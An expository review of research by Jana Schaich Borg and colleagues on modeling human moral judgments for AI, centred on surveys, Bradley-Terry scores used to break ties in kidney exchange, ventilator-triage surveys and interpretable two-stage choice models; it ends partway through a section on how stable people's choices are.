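# Jana Schaich Borg on building human moral judgment into AI

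## Schaich Borg's work and the argument of "Moral AI"

Jana Schaich Borg is a neuroscientist and data scientist at Duke University's Social Science Research Institute. She studies how people make decisions that affect others, and since about 2017 she has worked on ways to build human moral judgment into artificial intelligence (AI). She does this work mainly with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. The three set out their case in the book *Moral AI: And How We Get There* (2024).

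Their plan, roughly, is to ask many people what they think is right in one kind of case, fit a statistical model to the answers, and use the model to guide a machine or advise a person. They have worked most on the question of which patient should get a donated kidney. Nearly all of this work is joint, and the views in the book and papers are the group's. But Schaich Borg alone wrote two papers on why research in AI ethics so rarely changes what companies build.

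### From brain scans to algorithms

Schaich Borg's early research used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain as a sign of activity. In 2006 Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues, already including Sinnott-Armstrong, tested three principles from moral philosophy in *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments*. Consequentialism holds, roughly, that people ought to do whatever has the best results overall. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing holds that doing harm needs more justification than letting it happen. The Doctrine of Double Effect holds that harm someone intends, as an end or as a means, needs more justification than harm the person merely foresees.

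Twenty-four people lay in the scanner and read 36 short scenarios, 24 about harm to people and 12, for comparison, about damage to valued possessions. In one, the reader is locked in a room and sees six people held in a machine. The three on the left will die unless the reader pushes a button, in which case the three on the right die instead. In other scenarios, the number of victims differed or the harm was a means of saving others. After each scenario, participants said whether the act was wrong and whether they would do it.

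Participants said they would act only 9% of the time when the same number of people would die either way, but 31% of the time when acting would save lives on balance. So both the consequences and a reluctance to act affected their choices. They were also less willing to cause harm on purpose than as a side effect.

The scans partly contradicted the team's predictions. The team had expected the thought of harmful action to engage brain areas associated with emotion, but choices between action and inaction with equal deaths raised activity in areas associated with reasoning and lowered it in areas associated with emotion. Intended harm and cases where saving more people required a harmful act showed the reverse pattern. In informal conversations afterwards, almost all participants could explain their choices in the cases about action with some version of the doing/allowing distinction. When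 asked about intended harm, they often fell back on remarks like "I don't know, it's just not right!"

The brain findings are tentative. The sample was small and young, and the team did not correct its statistics for the number of brain locations it tested. It also found no significant link between brain activity and the answers people gave. The behavioral results are more relevant to the later AI work. They suggest that people respond to several moral factors at once and can put only some of them into words, so a method that asks people which factors matter will probably miss some. Schaich Borg and her co-authors added that no experiment of this kind can determine which acts are really wrong, and the same limit applies to a model trained on survey answers.

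According to the publication list on Duke University's page *Jana Schaich Borg*, she next worked on imaging studies of disgust and of psychopathy, recordings from the brains of rats deciding whether to make a sacrifice to spare another rat distress, and statistical methods for the large datasets that such recordings produce. The first AI paper on the list dates from 2017.

### Two routes to a moral machine

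*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which Schaich Borg co-wrote with Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and others, points out that AI researchers have general theories of rational choice but nothing comparable for moral choice. An improvement to a general theory carries over to many applications. The paper considers two ways to avoid improvising a separate set of moral rules for each application.

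One way is to extend game theory, the mathematics of decisions among several parties. The paper's example is the trust game. Player 1 has $100 and gives up some of it, say $50. The experimenter triples this to $150 and hands it to player 2, who may return any part. If player 2 returns $75, player 1 ends up with $125. A player 2 who cares only about money returns nothing, and a player 1 who foresees this gives nothing. Real people usually give in both roles. According to the paper, keeping everything is wrong because player 1 took a risk that made the gain possible. The analysis therefore has to account for what the players did earlier, and adding some concern for others to each player's payoff doesn't do that. The paper proposes solving the game, adjusting each player's preferences in light of the solution, and solving it again.

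Game theory also leaves out some moral distinctions. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill a different person. The standard diagram of this game is symmetric, yet many people think diverting the train is wrong and leaving it alone is not. This is the doing/allowing distinction from the 2006 experiment, and the paper suggests capturing it by labeling one option at each decision as passive.

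The other way is machine learning. Researchers describe each dilemma as a list of features, collect human judgments about it, and train a program to predict the judgments. The group's later work mostly took this route. One worry is that a machine trained on human judgments can never be morally better than the people who supplied them. Conitzer and colleagues reply that pooling many people's views can cancel out individual mistakes, and that a model may reveal general principles nobody had noticed. Pooling can reduce errors that differ from person to person, but it doesn't correct a prejudice that most of the respondents share.

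Five years later, Schaich Borg, Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong joined Awad, Levine and fifteen others in setting out a broader program in *Computational ethics*. The paper proposes a computer-aided version of reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. For example, giving kidneys first to patients in better general health may seem reasonable, but designers who check the algorithm's results may find that poorer patients, who tend to have more additional illnesses, keep losing out. They then revise the principle and test it again. The paper also acknowledges that people who rely on moral AI may fail to develop their own moral reasoning.

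Conitzer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, believes the gap that prompted it remains. In the single-author paper *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2024), Conitzer observes that moral reasoning still has no broadly accepted framework like those for logic and strategic choice, and that this raises the question of how far to trust machines with it.

### What the book covers

*Moral AI* has seven chapters, and the first five survey problems. Szczęch's *Sztuczna Inteligencja* (2025), a review in the Polish journal *Teologia i Moralność*, gives the fullest published account of them. Chapter 1 defines AI as a computer system that pursues goals set by humans and makes adequately reliable predictions, recommendations or decisions. It also lists what AI lacked at the time, such as common sense and multi-step planning. Parts of that list, especially planning, have quickly become outdated.

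The chapter on safety contrasts Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race with the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that such fears resemble worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It then covers more immediate harms, including phishing, deepfakes and military use. The book treats the right to privacy as control over information about oneself. It explains that the usual protections fail because hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and because combining several "anonymous" databases makes it possible to identify almost everybody in them. The fairness chapter looks at programs that help American judges decide whom to hold before trial. These programs can distribute burdens unfairly across groups. They can also make the procedure unfair, because a defendant cannot effectively challenge a recommendation that nobody can explain.

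Chapter 5 discusses who is responsible when AI does harm, using the example of the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The candidates include the safety driver, the pedestrian, the engineers, Uber, the state government and the AI itself. "Moral AI" does not pick one. It argues that as long as responsibility is unclear, nobody has much reason to make the systems safer, and victims struggle to get compensation.

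### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Chapter 6 contains the group's own proposal. It begins with the *top-down approach*, which gives a machine a general moral theory or set of rules to apply to the facts. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. According to a review by Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics education project at the University of Texas, the group considers these laws far too simple for the situations AI will meet. Philosophers could supply a more detailed theory, but they disagree. For example, a strict rule of truthfulness forbids lying to Nazis about a family hidden in the basement, while a theory that judges acts by their consequences requires the lie.

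Settling on one theory would not be enough either. The 2017 paper pointed out that a simple rule to produce the best consequences, applied literally, would favor killing a healthy patient to supply organs to five others. Programmers could add exceptions, but according to the book they would never finish adding them. Duties also conflict, as when a surgeon has one kidney and two patients who need it. A rule to care for every patient is too vague to help there, and the machine needs some way to rank duties in cases nobody has foreseen.

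The *bottom-up approach* trains a machine on many human moral judgments without giving it a theory. This avoids philosophers' disagreements over which theory is right, but it has other problems. The training data may be too limited or of the wrong type, so that patterns that fit the old cases fail in new ones. Real decisions involve more than any dataset records. The machine would also learn moral views that some people find reprehensible. Finally, such a system has trouble explaining why it reached one conclusion over another, which is a serious defect if a patient or a defendant is owed a reason.

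The group's *hybrid approach* takes something from each. People first say which features matter morally, and a model then learns from people's choices how much each feature counts. A *morally relevant feature* is a fact about a case, such as a patient's age, that people think should affect the decision. In 2017 the group planned to draw these features from the philosophy and psychology literature, but by the time of the book it was getting them from open-ended surveys of ordinary people. A second group of people then makes *pairwise comparisons*, choosing between two described options, here two patients who need the same kidney.

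The resulting model should be *interpretable*, meaning that a person can read and correct its reasons for an output. Schaich Borg commits to this in *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, her slides for a talk at the US National Academies. She contrasts interpretable models with "black box" models and argues that people who inspect a model of their own judgments may learn what they think and why.

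The hybrid doesn't require people to agree on a theory first, and anyone can see what the model weighs. But it doesn't solve the problem of reprehensible views, because someone still has to decide whose answers to count. The 2017 paper left that choice open. It said a system could follow one person or group, combine models of many people by voting, or use only the values that everyone shares.

The book also accepts that an AI that faithfully copied human judgment would copy human mistakes. It therefore aims to model what people would judge if they were better informed, an approach it calls "artificial improved democracy". One proposed test is to find out what respondents know about transplants, fill the gaps in their knowledge, and ask them again.

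### Getting ethics into practice

The last chapter of *Moral AI* is about organizations. According to Szczęch, it gives several reasons why products fall short of published ethical principles. The principles have no legal force. Developers have no training in decisions with moral consequences, and the tools meant to help them don't account for how little builders and users talk to each other. Companies want a profitable product quickly, and after releasing it they would rather add to it than go back and fix ethical problems. They also have no accepted measure of "moral impact" that a manager could track.

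The authors respond with five calls to action:

- spread the technical tools for moral AI more widely
- share knowledge of which practices work
- train people in AI ethics
- involve users in discussion
- put public policies on moral AI in place

The training they have in mind is for many people besides engineers. Ethics Unwrapped lists data scientists, designers, product managers, marketers and executives among those who should learn how their separate decisions add up to a moral outcome. The chapter also challenges the start-up habit of failing fast and often, which does little harm to the company but may do serious harm to the people its product fails.

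Schaich Borg had published much of this diagnosis on her own before the book appeared. In *Four investment areas for ethical AI* (2021), she argued that principles and technical tools had little effect on the AI that companies make, and that society has to invest in four areas together because each depends on the others. In *The AI Field Needs Translational Ethical AI Research* (2022), she noted that medicine and ecology had once found a similar gap between their discoveries and what people did with them. Both fields responded by funding research on which methods get laboratory results into daily use. She calls the equivalent for her own field "Translational Ethical AI" and says that AI researchers have a moral duty to build it.

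The comparison with medicine is good up to a point, but a hospital trying out a new treatment usually knows what success would look like, while a company trying to make its hiring software fair may not. Schaich Borg raised this difficulty in an interview with the careers platform herCAREER, where she counted more than twenty official definitions of fairness and asked whether fairness between men and women means equal access or making up for past discrimination. She thinks engineers cannot settle that for everyone else, and describes AI as "just a lens" on questions that society has to answer anyway.

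She takes a similar view of regulation, which she expects always to be too slow and never sufficient, "but without regulation – there is no chance." She would also like people to approach the subject as part of their own moral growth, not as "policewomen". That is unusual in a field that tends to rely on checklists, and it fits her hope that building a moral model will teach people something about themselves.

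### How reviewers received the book

Ethics Unwrapped strongly recommends *Moral AI* as accessible and thorough, but finds the authors slightly too relaxed about catastrophic risk. It discusses the chapters on privacy, bias and responsibility only briefly, on the grounds that others have covered those topics well. The distributor, Independent Publishers Group, quotes *Nature* on its page for the book as calling it "a stimulating analysis of moral dilemmas in AI".

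Szczęch, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Lublin, is much more critical of the book. He finds the first five chapters superficial and only loosely tied to the subject. He considers chapter 6 the most important and original, but it is also the shortest, with about fifteen pages on how to build morality into a machine. He complains that the authors never say which ethical theory their list of basic values comes from, and that they often write about AI as if it were a conscious agent after declining to decide whether it is one. He also cannot tell who the book is for, since beginners need the opening chapters and developers need only the last.

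He objects mainly to the plan to improve on people's actual judgments. He points out that answers change with the wording and order of survey questions, and with how researchers present the missing information. He expects results that nobody can replicate and that hold for only one culture. The group can hardly dispute the premise, since it wrote in 2017 that people answer the same dilemma differently when the description changes. Experiments can measure whether the effect is large enough to spoil a model.

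Szczęch also argues that ranking improved judgments above ordinary ones assumes a single true ethics, whereas he sees giving the kidney to patient A as neither better nor worse than giving it to patient B. This seems hasty, because people can regret, by their own standards, a choice they made in ignorance, without believing in one true ethics. And a hospital with one kidney and two patients needs some rule for choosing, even if both choices are far better than wasting the kidney. His stronger objection is to ask why a "democratic" ethics should be better than the alternatives, and he thinks the book gives this question too little space.

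## Turning survey answers into a rule for allocating kidneys

The group first carried out every step of its hybrid approach in a study of kidney exchange. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked people which facts about patients should matter, turned their choices between patients into scores, and built the scores into software like that used by real exchanges. Rachel Freedman, a computer scientist, did the work while at Duke. Their coauthors were Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and John Dickerson, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland.

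### How kidney exchange works

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor who is medically incompatible, often because of blood type. Kidney exchange lets such patients swap donors. For example, if one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, and another has type B and a type A donor, each donor can give to the other's patient. This is called a cycle, and some cycles include three or four pairs. Surgeons normally do all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger. That stranger's donor then gives to another patient, and so on.

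Choosing which cycles and chains to carry out is hard. A pair may fit into many of them but can take part in only one, because its donor has only one kidney to spare. Once cycles may include more than two pairs, finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands therefore use software to search for it. Someone has to define "best" before the software can start, and that raises the moral question of whom to favor.

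Often several combinations tie for the most transplants. In a pool of three pairs, for example, one patient might have type A blood and a type B donor, while the other two have type B blood and type A donors. The type A patient can swap donors with either of the others but not both, so one type B patient gets no kidney. Which one depends on details of the software unrelated to the patients. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use people's moral judgments to settle such ties.

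### From a list of features to a score

The team recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants read a short description of the kidney waiting list and imagined a country writing a new policy for it. Each named four features of patients that the policy morally ought to consider and four that it morally ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories, and the team dropped features that the US system already used, such as medical compatibility.

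Age came up most often, with 80 answers for using it and 10 against. Next came health that people see as under a patient's control, such as diet or drug use (53 for, 5 against), and general health unrelated to kidney disease (44 for, 9 against). Support then fell off sharply. Only 18 people wanted to consider whether a patient had dependents, such as small children, and only 9 a criminal record. The team kept the top three categories and gave each feature two possible values:

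- the patient is 30 or 70 years old
- the patient had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis
- the patient has no other major health problem or has skin cancer in remission

These combine into eight patient profiles, which make 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people from the same website saw every pair in random order and chose who should get the one available kidney. They took seven minutes on average, or about fifteen seconds per choice, and the fastest took a minute and a half.

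To turn the 8,092 answers into scores, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians also apply to contests between players. It gives each profile *i* a score p_i and assumes that

P(i chosen over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The top two profiles have scores of 1 and 0.236. The formula predicts that people choosing between them will pick the first about 81% of the time, or 1 / (1 + 0.236), and the second about 19%. Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the highest score to 1.

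| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | none | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | skin cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | none | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | none | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | skin cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | skin cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | none | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | skin cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

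Drinking counted for more than skin cancer. At either age, a light drinker with cancer ranked above a heavy drinker without it. Age counted for slightly more than drinking but less than drinking and cancer together, so the healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank ranked above the 30-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer.

The scores can't reproduce every answer exactly. In the paper's example, 100 people compare three patients, choosing *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times and *b* over *c* 58 times. The best-fitting scores are 1, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. Changing any score to fit one comparison better worsens the fit to another. In the real survey, seven free numbers summarize 28 comparisons.

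### Breaking ties

The adapted software first treats all patients alike and finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches for the highest total score among the patients who receive kidneys, without reducing the number of transplants.

The team had good reason for this caution. Nobody in the survey had to choose between, say, two young patients and three old ones, so the answers don't justify giving up a transplant to help a favored patient. The software always chooses a cycle that saves three people over one that saves two, even if one of the two has a top profile.

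Freedman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated exchange in which some pairs arrived and others left each day. They assumed that half of all matches would fall through, as many do in real life, for example because of a last-minute incompatibility. They ran the ordinary software and the adapted version 20 times each over five simulated years. Both matched about 62% of pairs. The rates could have differed, because each choice of whom to match changes who is left in the pool later.

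The ordinary software gave every patient profile about the same chance of a match. When the scores were used, pairs whose patient had the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, where the patient has type O and can take only a type O kidney, the donor has type AB and can give only to a type AB patient, or both. Other pairs found matches about equally often under either version.

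Breaking ties therefore matters more than it sounds. The total number of transplants stays roughly the same, so when one patient gains a transplant because of the scores, another loses one, usually someone whose blood type already made a match unlikely. The authors take no position on whether this counts for or against such priorities, but they expect it to hold for other weights and for real patients.

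They also checked whether the size of the scores matters. A score of 1 against 0.236 means that people rarely pass over the top profile, but it doesn't follow that saving a patient with that profile is four times as important. The team therefore kept the order and replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 at the top to 0.993 at the bottom. The results hardly changed, and Freedman and colleagues concluded on a poster about the study that only the order matters.

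This probably follows from the two-stage design. When the number of transplants is fixed, breaking many of the ties means choosing between one patient and another, and then only their order matters. The percentages in the table give the same order as the scores, so counting wins would have worked about as well as the Bradley-Terry model in this study. The model would be more useful for a survey with too many profiles for anyone to compare them all.

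Getting the order right is important, though, and it's hard to do without asking people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put the same 28 comparisons to several large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, 30 times each. All the models agreed with the 289 people on the best two and the worst two profiles. In between, many of them gave more weight to drinking than to age, while the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of other differences. Those models are out of date, and newer ones may come closer to people's answers. But an exchange that had used the older models' answers instead of the survey would have given some kidneys to different people.

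### What the participants were asked

Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not advocate using its weights in a real exchange. They claim only that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents such a system. Most objections concern the surveys, and Freedman and colleagues raise several of these themselves.

One objection is that Mechanical Turk workers have no special claim to decide who gets a kidney and may not represent the general population. The authors agree. They want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part, and they think whoever decides should have access to expert advice, for example on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. They add that medical training doesn't obviously help with every question, such as how much it should matter that a patient has small children. They leave open how to combine these groups' views.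 That may be the harder problem, since a surgeon and a patient with type O blood could want different rules.

Another limitation is that each feature has only two values. The authors say that a real exchange would need more, but adding values could change the ranking of the features. The scores predict that people will choose a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker over a healthy 70-year-old light drinker about 60% of the time. If the patients had been 45 and 55, drinking might well have counted for more than age. The results therefore show that people cared more about a gap of forty years than about the difference between one drink a month and five a day, not that they care more about age than about drinking in general.

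The surveys also described a waiting list, where patients wait for a stranger's kidney, rather than an exchange, where each patient brings a donor on whom someone else's transplant may depend. If they had been asked about an exchange, participants might have thought that bringing a donor gave every patient an equal claim, regardless of past drinking. Freedman and colleagues do not discuss this difference. A later Duke team led by Schaich Borg and Conitzer built a prototype website to ask which factors kidney exchange algorithms should and should not use, according to the Duke Bass Connections project page, *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*.

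Finally, the instructions for the open-ended survey gave age as an example of a feature, which probably led more people to name it. The authors reply that age had come up often in informal trials and that kidney policy already uses it to some extent, so they hoped the effect was small. They also acknowledge that people name whatever comes to mind. Perhaps 30 participants would have agreed that a criminal record should count if asked directly.

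### The same first step for ventilators

A later pair of surveys suggests that what comes to mind is a poor guide to what people care about. Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, studied the shortage of ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In June 2020 they asked 525 people in the UK, a sample matched to the population in age and gender, which patient features doctors should and should not consider if there were too few ventilators.

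Age was again the most common answer (81%), and the instructions had again used it as an example. General health (73%) and the prospect of recovery (72%) followed. People most often wanted to rule out race (56%), gender (45%) and economic status (41%). Ten people refused to name any feature that should count, and five of them said the whole idea was unfair or discriminatory.

Late in 2020, 505 other people rated 30 features on a scale from −3 (should count strongly against the patient) to +3 (strongly in favor). Only 3% of the earlier group had mentioned pregnancy, but 86% of the raters thought it should count in a patient's favor. Most of the earlier group had named age, but its average rating was only 0.47, slightly in favor of the older patient, and 21% of the raters thought that being older should count against someone.

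This casts doubt on how the kidney study selected its features. The team had dropped dependents because only 18 people mentioned them, yet 57% of the British raters thought that having dependents should help a patient. The British raters' mild attitude to age also contrasts with the kidney survey, in which a 30-year-old always beat a 70-year-old who was otherwise the same. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the countries, treatments and questions differed. Someone who rates old age as neutral may still pick the younger patient when forced to choose. But the two types of question would lead a designer to rather different rules.

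Many of the raters also wanted to consider past behavior. About 46% thought a history of violent crime should count against a patient, compared with 21% for serious non-violent crime, and 44% said the same of patients who had caught the virus by taking needless risks. The British Medical Association's guidance focused on medical benefit, but Chan and colleagues do not conclude that it should change. They say nobody should draw moral conclusions directly from such surveys, although a publicly funded hospital has some reason to respond to the public's values. They also note that participants might have answered differently if they had discussed the arguments for and against each feature.

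### One ranking for people who disagree

The Bradley-Terry model pools everyone's answers, which hides disagreement. A prediction of 81% could mean that everyone usually favors the same answer but sometimes chooses the other, or that 81% of people are certain of one answer and 19% are certain of the opposite. The adapted software treats both cases alike and favors the top profile in every tie.

Freedman took up this objection in her own paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), which used the same survey answers but borrowed a model economists use to estimate demand for products. The model estimates how the weights people give to age, drinking and cancer vary across the population. Whenever a new pair joins the simulated exchange, the software draws one set of weights at random from this distribution. It uses those weights to score the patients who could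 receive that pair's kidney, so minority views decide some of the ties.

She measured success by where the recipient's profile fell in the randomly drawn ranking, from 1 (most preferred) to 8 (least preferred). Over 50 simulated runs, the median of the average rank was 3.24 with the varied weights, 3.66 with the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three versions matched about 62% of patients. Patients with unpopular profiles did better with the varied weights than with the single set of scores, but worse than with no priorities.

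The ranks are weaker evidence than they look, because the measure uses the same rankings that the new software is designed to satisfy, so the software was almost certain to win. A patient's chances also now depend partly on whose values are picked in the draw. Some people would find that fairer than letting the majority win every time and others would find it arbitrary, but the survey didn't include that question.

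People's judgments can also be biased. Freedman and colleagues left race out of the patient descriptions so that the model couldn't learn to use it, but they accept that subtler biases could remain. For instance, the preference for patients without other illnesses could disadvantage poorer patients, as in the kidney example from *Computational ethics*.

### What real exchanges use

The published rules of the US and British national exchanges contain no weights of this type. The version of the US rules that took effect in October 2024 (Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, 2024) gives each possible match 100 points and then adds more. A patient gets 0.07 points for each day of waiting, 100 for having joined before turning 18 and 150 for having donated an organ. A hard-to-place donor adds up to 500, and a patient whose immune system would react against nearly all donors gets up to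 2,000. No points are based on drinking, other illnesses or age in adulthood. The software picks the set of exchanges with the most points, so besides breaking ties, the points can let one patient who is very hard to match outweigh several others.

Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in real exchanges as opaque and ad hoc, which is a little harsh for the United States. In 2015, Woodbury and Stewart's *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points* explained a proposed set of points for public comment. The researchers behind the proposal had rerun 136 past matching rounds under 24 point systems to see who would gain. But their goals were more transplants and fairer access for hard-to-match patients, and they didn't ask the public which patients deserve priority. The planners also considered a more advanced system, based partly on Dickerson's earlier research, in which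 software could learn the points from data to meet the committee's goals. They put it off, in part because they hadn't worked out how to explain such priorities to patients in a fully transparent way.

The British rules look more like the group's design. *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026), the policy of the UK's transplant service, NHSBT, has the software first maximize the number of two-way exchanges, because these are simpler, and then the total number of transplants. The software uses a score for each match only to break ties that remain after two more such steps. But the score depends on how many earlier rounds the patient has been through, how hard the patient is to match, how well the tissues fit and how close the donors are in age. The patient's own age matters elsewhere in the policy, which bars offering an altruistic stranger's kidney to anyone 30 or more years older than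 the donor.

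## Whether the models capture how people judge

The kidney exchange study gave every patient profile its own score, which is practical only when there are few profiles. Four features with three values each make 81 profiles, and the group's later surveys describe patients in thousands of ways. With that many profiles, a model has to calculate a patient's score from the features, usually by multiplying each one by a fixed weight and adding the results. It also has to assume that people who favor a patient today would favor the same patient next week. Schaich Borg and her co-authors have tested the assumptions of fixed weights and stable choices and found problems with both.

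### How people explain their choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. They said which facts about patients should count, then chose between two patients in each of three comparisons and explained their choices. The interviewers built the first comparison from two features that the participant had just called relevant, one favoring each patient. The second and third comparisons were the same for everyone. The team took them from an earlier survey, reported in Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues' *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), because people in that survey had often changed their answers to them. The interview participants split 14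 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

Some people counted the same feature for different reasons. Several thought a patient's past drinking mattered because it might predict how well the patient would care for a new kidney. Others thought patients should be held responsible for what they had done. A survey that records only choices could assign drinking the same weight for both groups, even though they might well disagree about a patient who had since stopped.

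Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise adjusted a feature before weighing it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent causes enormous suffering, whether it happens to one child or two. Some counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two cared about dependents only if the patient or the children were young. Fixed weights cannot represent any of this, because they make the step from one child to two count as much as the step from none to one, and they make a child count the same whatever the patient's age.

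In hard cases many people used a *heuristic*, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the information. In one comparison, the first patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the second had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant found the choice very difficult and decided by years of life. Another felt that the pluses and minuses canceled out and gave the kidney to the first patient, who had waited longer. Others kept a tally. In another comparison, one participant gave one patient three points, for dependents, years of life and normal weight, and the other patient two, for working hours and time on the list.

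The usual models are partly right. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, most participants said that giving each feature a weight came closest to how they decide. But while they could say which features weighed more, they couldn't say by how much.

Four participants changed their minds during the conversation. One first said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their decisions.

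Twenty people are too few to show how common each rule is, and each person made only three choices. People may also be wrong about why they chose as they did, or unable to explain it, as in the 2006 brain-scanning experiment. Still, if even half of these accounts are roughly accurate, no single formula with fixed weights describes everyone.

The interviewers also asked whether AI could help doctors with these decisions. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought it might be useful, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One hoped to let the computer "do the cold math" and be spared the guilt, while another was frightened of a system without empathy. These views date from 2024, and people who agree to online interviews may be more comfortable with technology than most.

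### People who would rather not choose

Surveys usually make undecided people pick someone, as the kidney exchange survey did. *Indecision Modeling* (2020), by Duncan McElfresh, Schaich Borg and others, reports a small experiment on what this conceals. The team gave two groups 15 choices about who should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also say that a coin flip should decide.

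If undecided people choose at random when they have to pick a patient, counting each coin-flip answer as half a vote for each patient should reproduce the first group's results. It didn't, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Forcing people to choose can therefore skew the results. For example, if four people favor one patient, five favor the other and seven can't decide, the winner depends on how those seven answer when they have to choose.

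Other researchers have since studied the issue in chatbots. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tests whether language models show the same disagreement and indecision as people or settle on different ways of allocating care.

### A model that edits before it adds

One interview participant worried about AI systems because "they don't have my thought process." Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, cite this participant's concern and propose a model that tries to meet it. The model has two stages. First it edits each feature with a rule that it learns from the person's choices. A rule may ignore the feature, turn it into a yes or no, or make each extra year of life count for less than the one before. It may also vary with another feature, so that years of life count differently for patients with and without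 children. Then the model adds up the edited values for each patient and compares the totals:

P(A chosen over B) = σ( Σ [h_i(A_i) − h_i(B_i)] )

Here A_i is patient A's value for feature *i*, h_i is the editing rule for that feature, and σ converts the difference between the totals into a probability, which is 50% when the totals are equal. With the usual choice of σ, this is a Bradley-Terry model whose scores come from the edited features. If every rule just multiplies its feature by a fixed weight, the formula reduces to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that the interviews gave reason to doubt.

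Cousins and colleagues also prove that a person's choices always fit this two-stage formula if they meet three general conditions and a technical one. First, swapping the order of the two patients must make no difference. Second, the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C must together determine the probability of choosing A over C. Third, the effect of changing two features at once must follow from the effects of changing each alone, apart from a few features that may alter how the others count.

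But the proof concerns choices, and quite different reasoning can produce the same choices. People also sometimes break the conditions. The authors ask whether a model that rules out such lapses follows the process people actually use or an idealized version of it, and they leave the question open.

They tried the model on data from the two surveys by Boerstler and colleagues, using the 15 and 40 people who remained after data cleaning. These participants made more than 300 usable choices each, on average. For one participant in the first survey, P4, the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two. Years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and past crimes hardly mattered.

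Logistic regression also showed that dependents and drinking counted most for P4, but it didn't capture the threshold or the link between dependents and years of life. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, captured both but predicted only 70% of the choices the team held back for testing, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 78% for the two-stage model.

The table below gives the share of held-back choices that each method predicted correctly across all the people studied. The team fitted a separate model to each person, and the last column covers five artificial decision-makers.

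| Method | First survey (15 people) | Second survey (40 people) | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model predicts real people's choices hardly better than logistic regression does, but it has the advantage that a person can read its rules. It did clearly better on the simulated decision-makers, but the team had programmed these with heuristics from the interviews. One simulated decision-maker, for example, gave a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The simulation shows that the method can usually recover such rules where they exist. The near tie on real data suggests that the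 participants used them less often than the interviews imply, or that the rules seldom changed which patient they chose. The surveys may also have hidden the rules, because a threshold is hard to detect when a patient can have only zero, one or two children.

A good fit doesn't prove that P4 thinks this way. The model also cannot represent someone who prefers patients of normal weight to both underweight and obese ones, because the team required every feature to count in one direction only. A next step would be to show P4 the fitted rules and ask whether P4 recognizes them. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies of this sort are still needed to establish whether people understand and trust the models.

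### Asking the same question again

The two-stage model still describes each person by one fixed set of rules. Boerstler and colleagues had already found reason to doubt that people have such a set. They invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 comparisons. Six of the comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order. The analysis covers 19 people in the first survey and 52 in the second.

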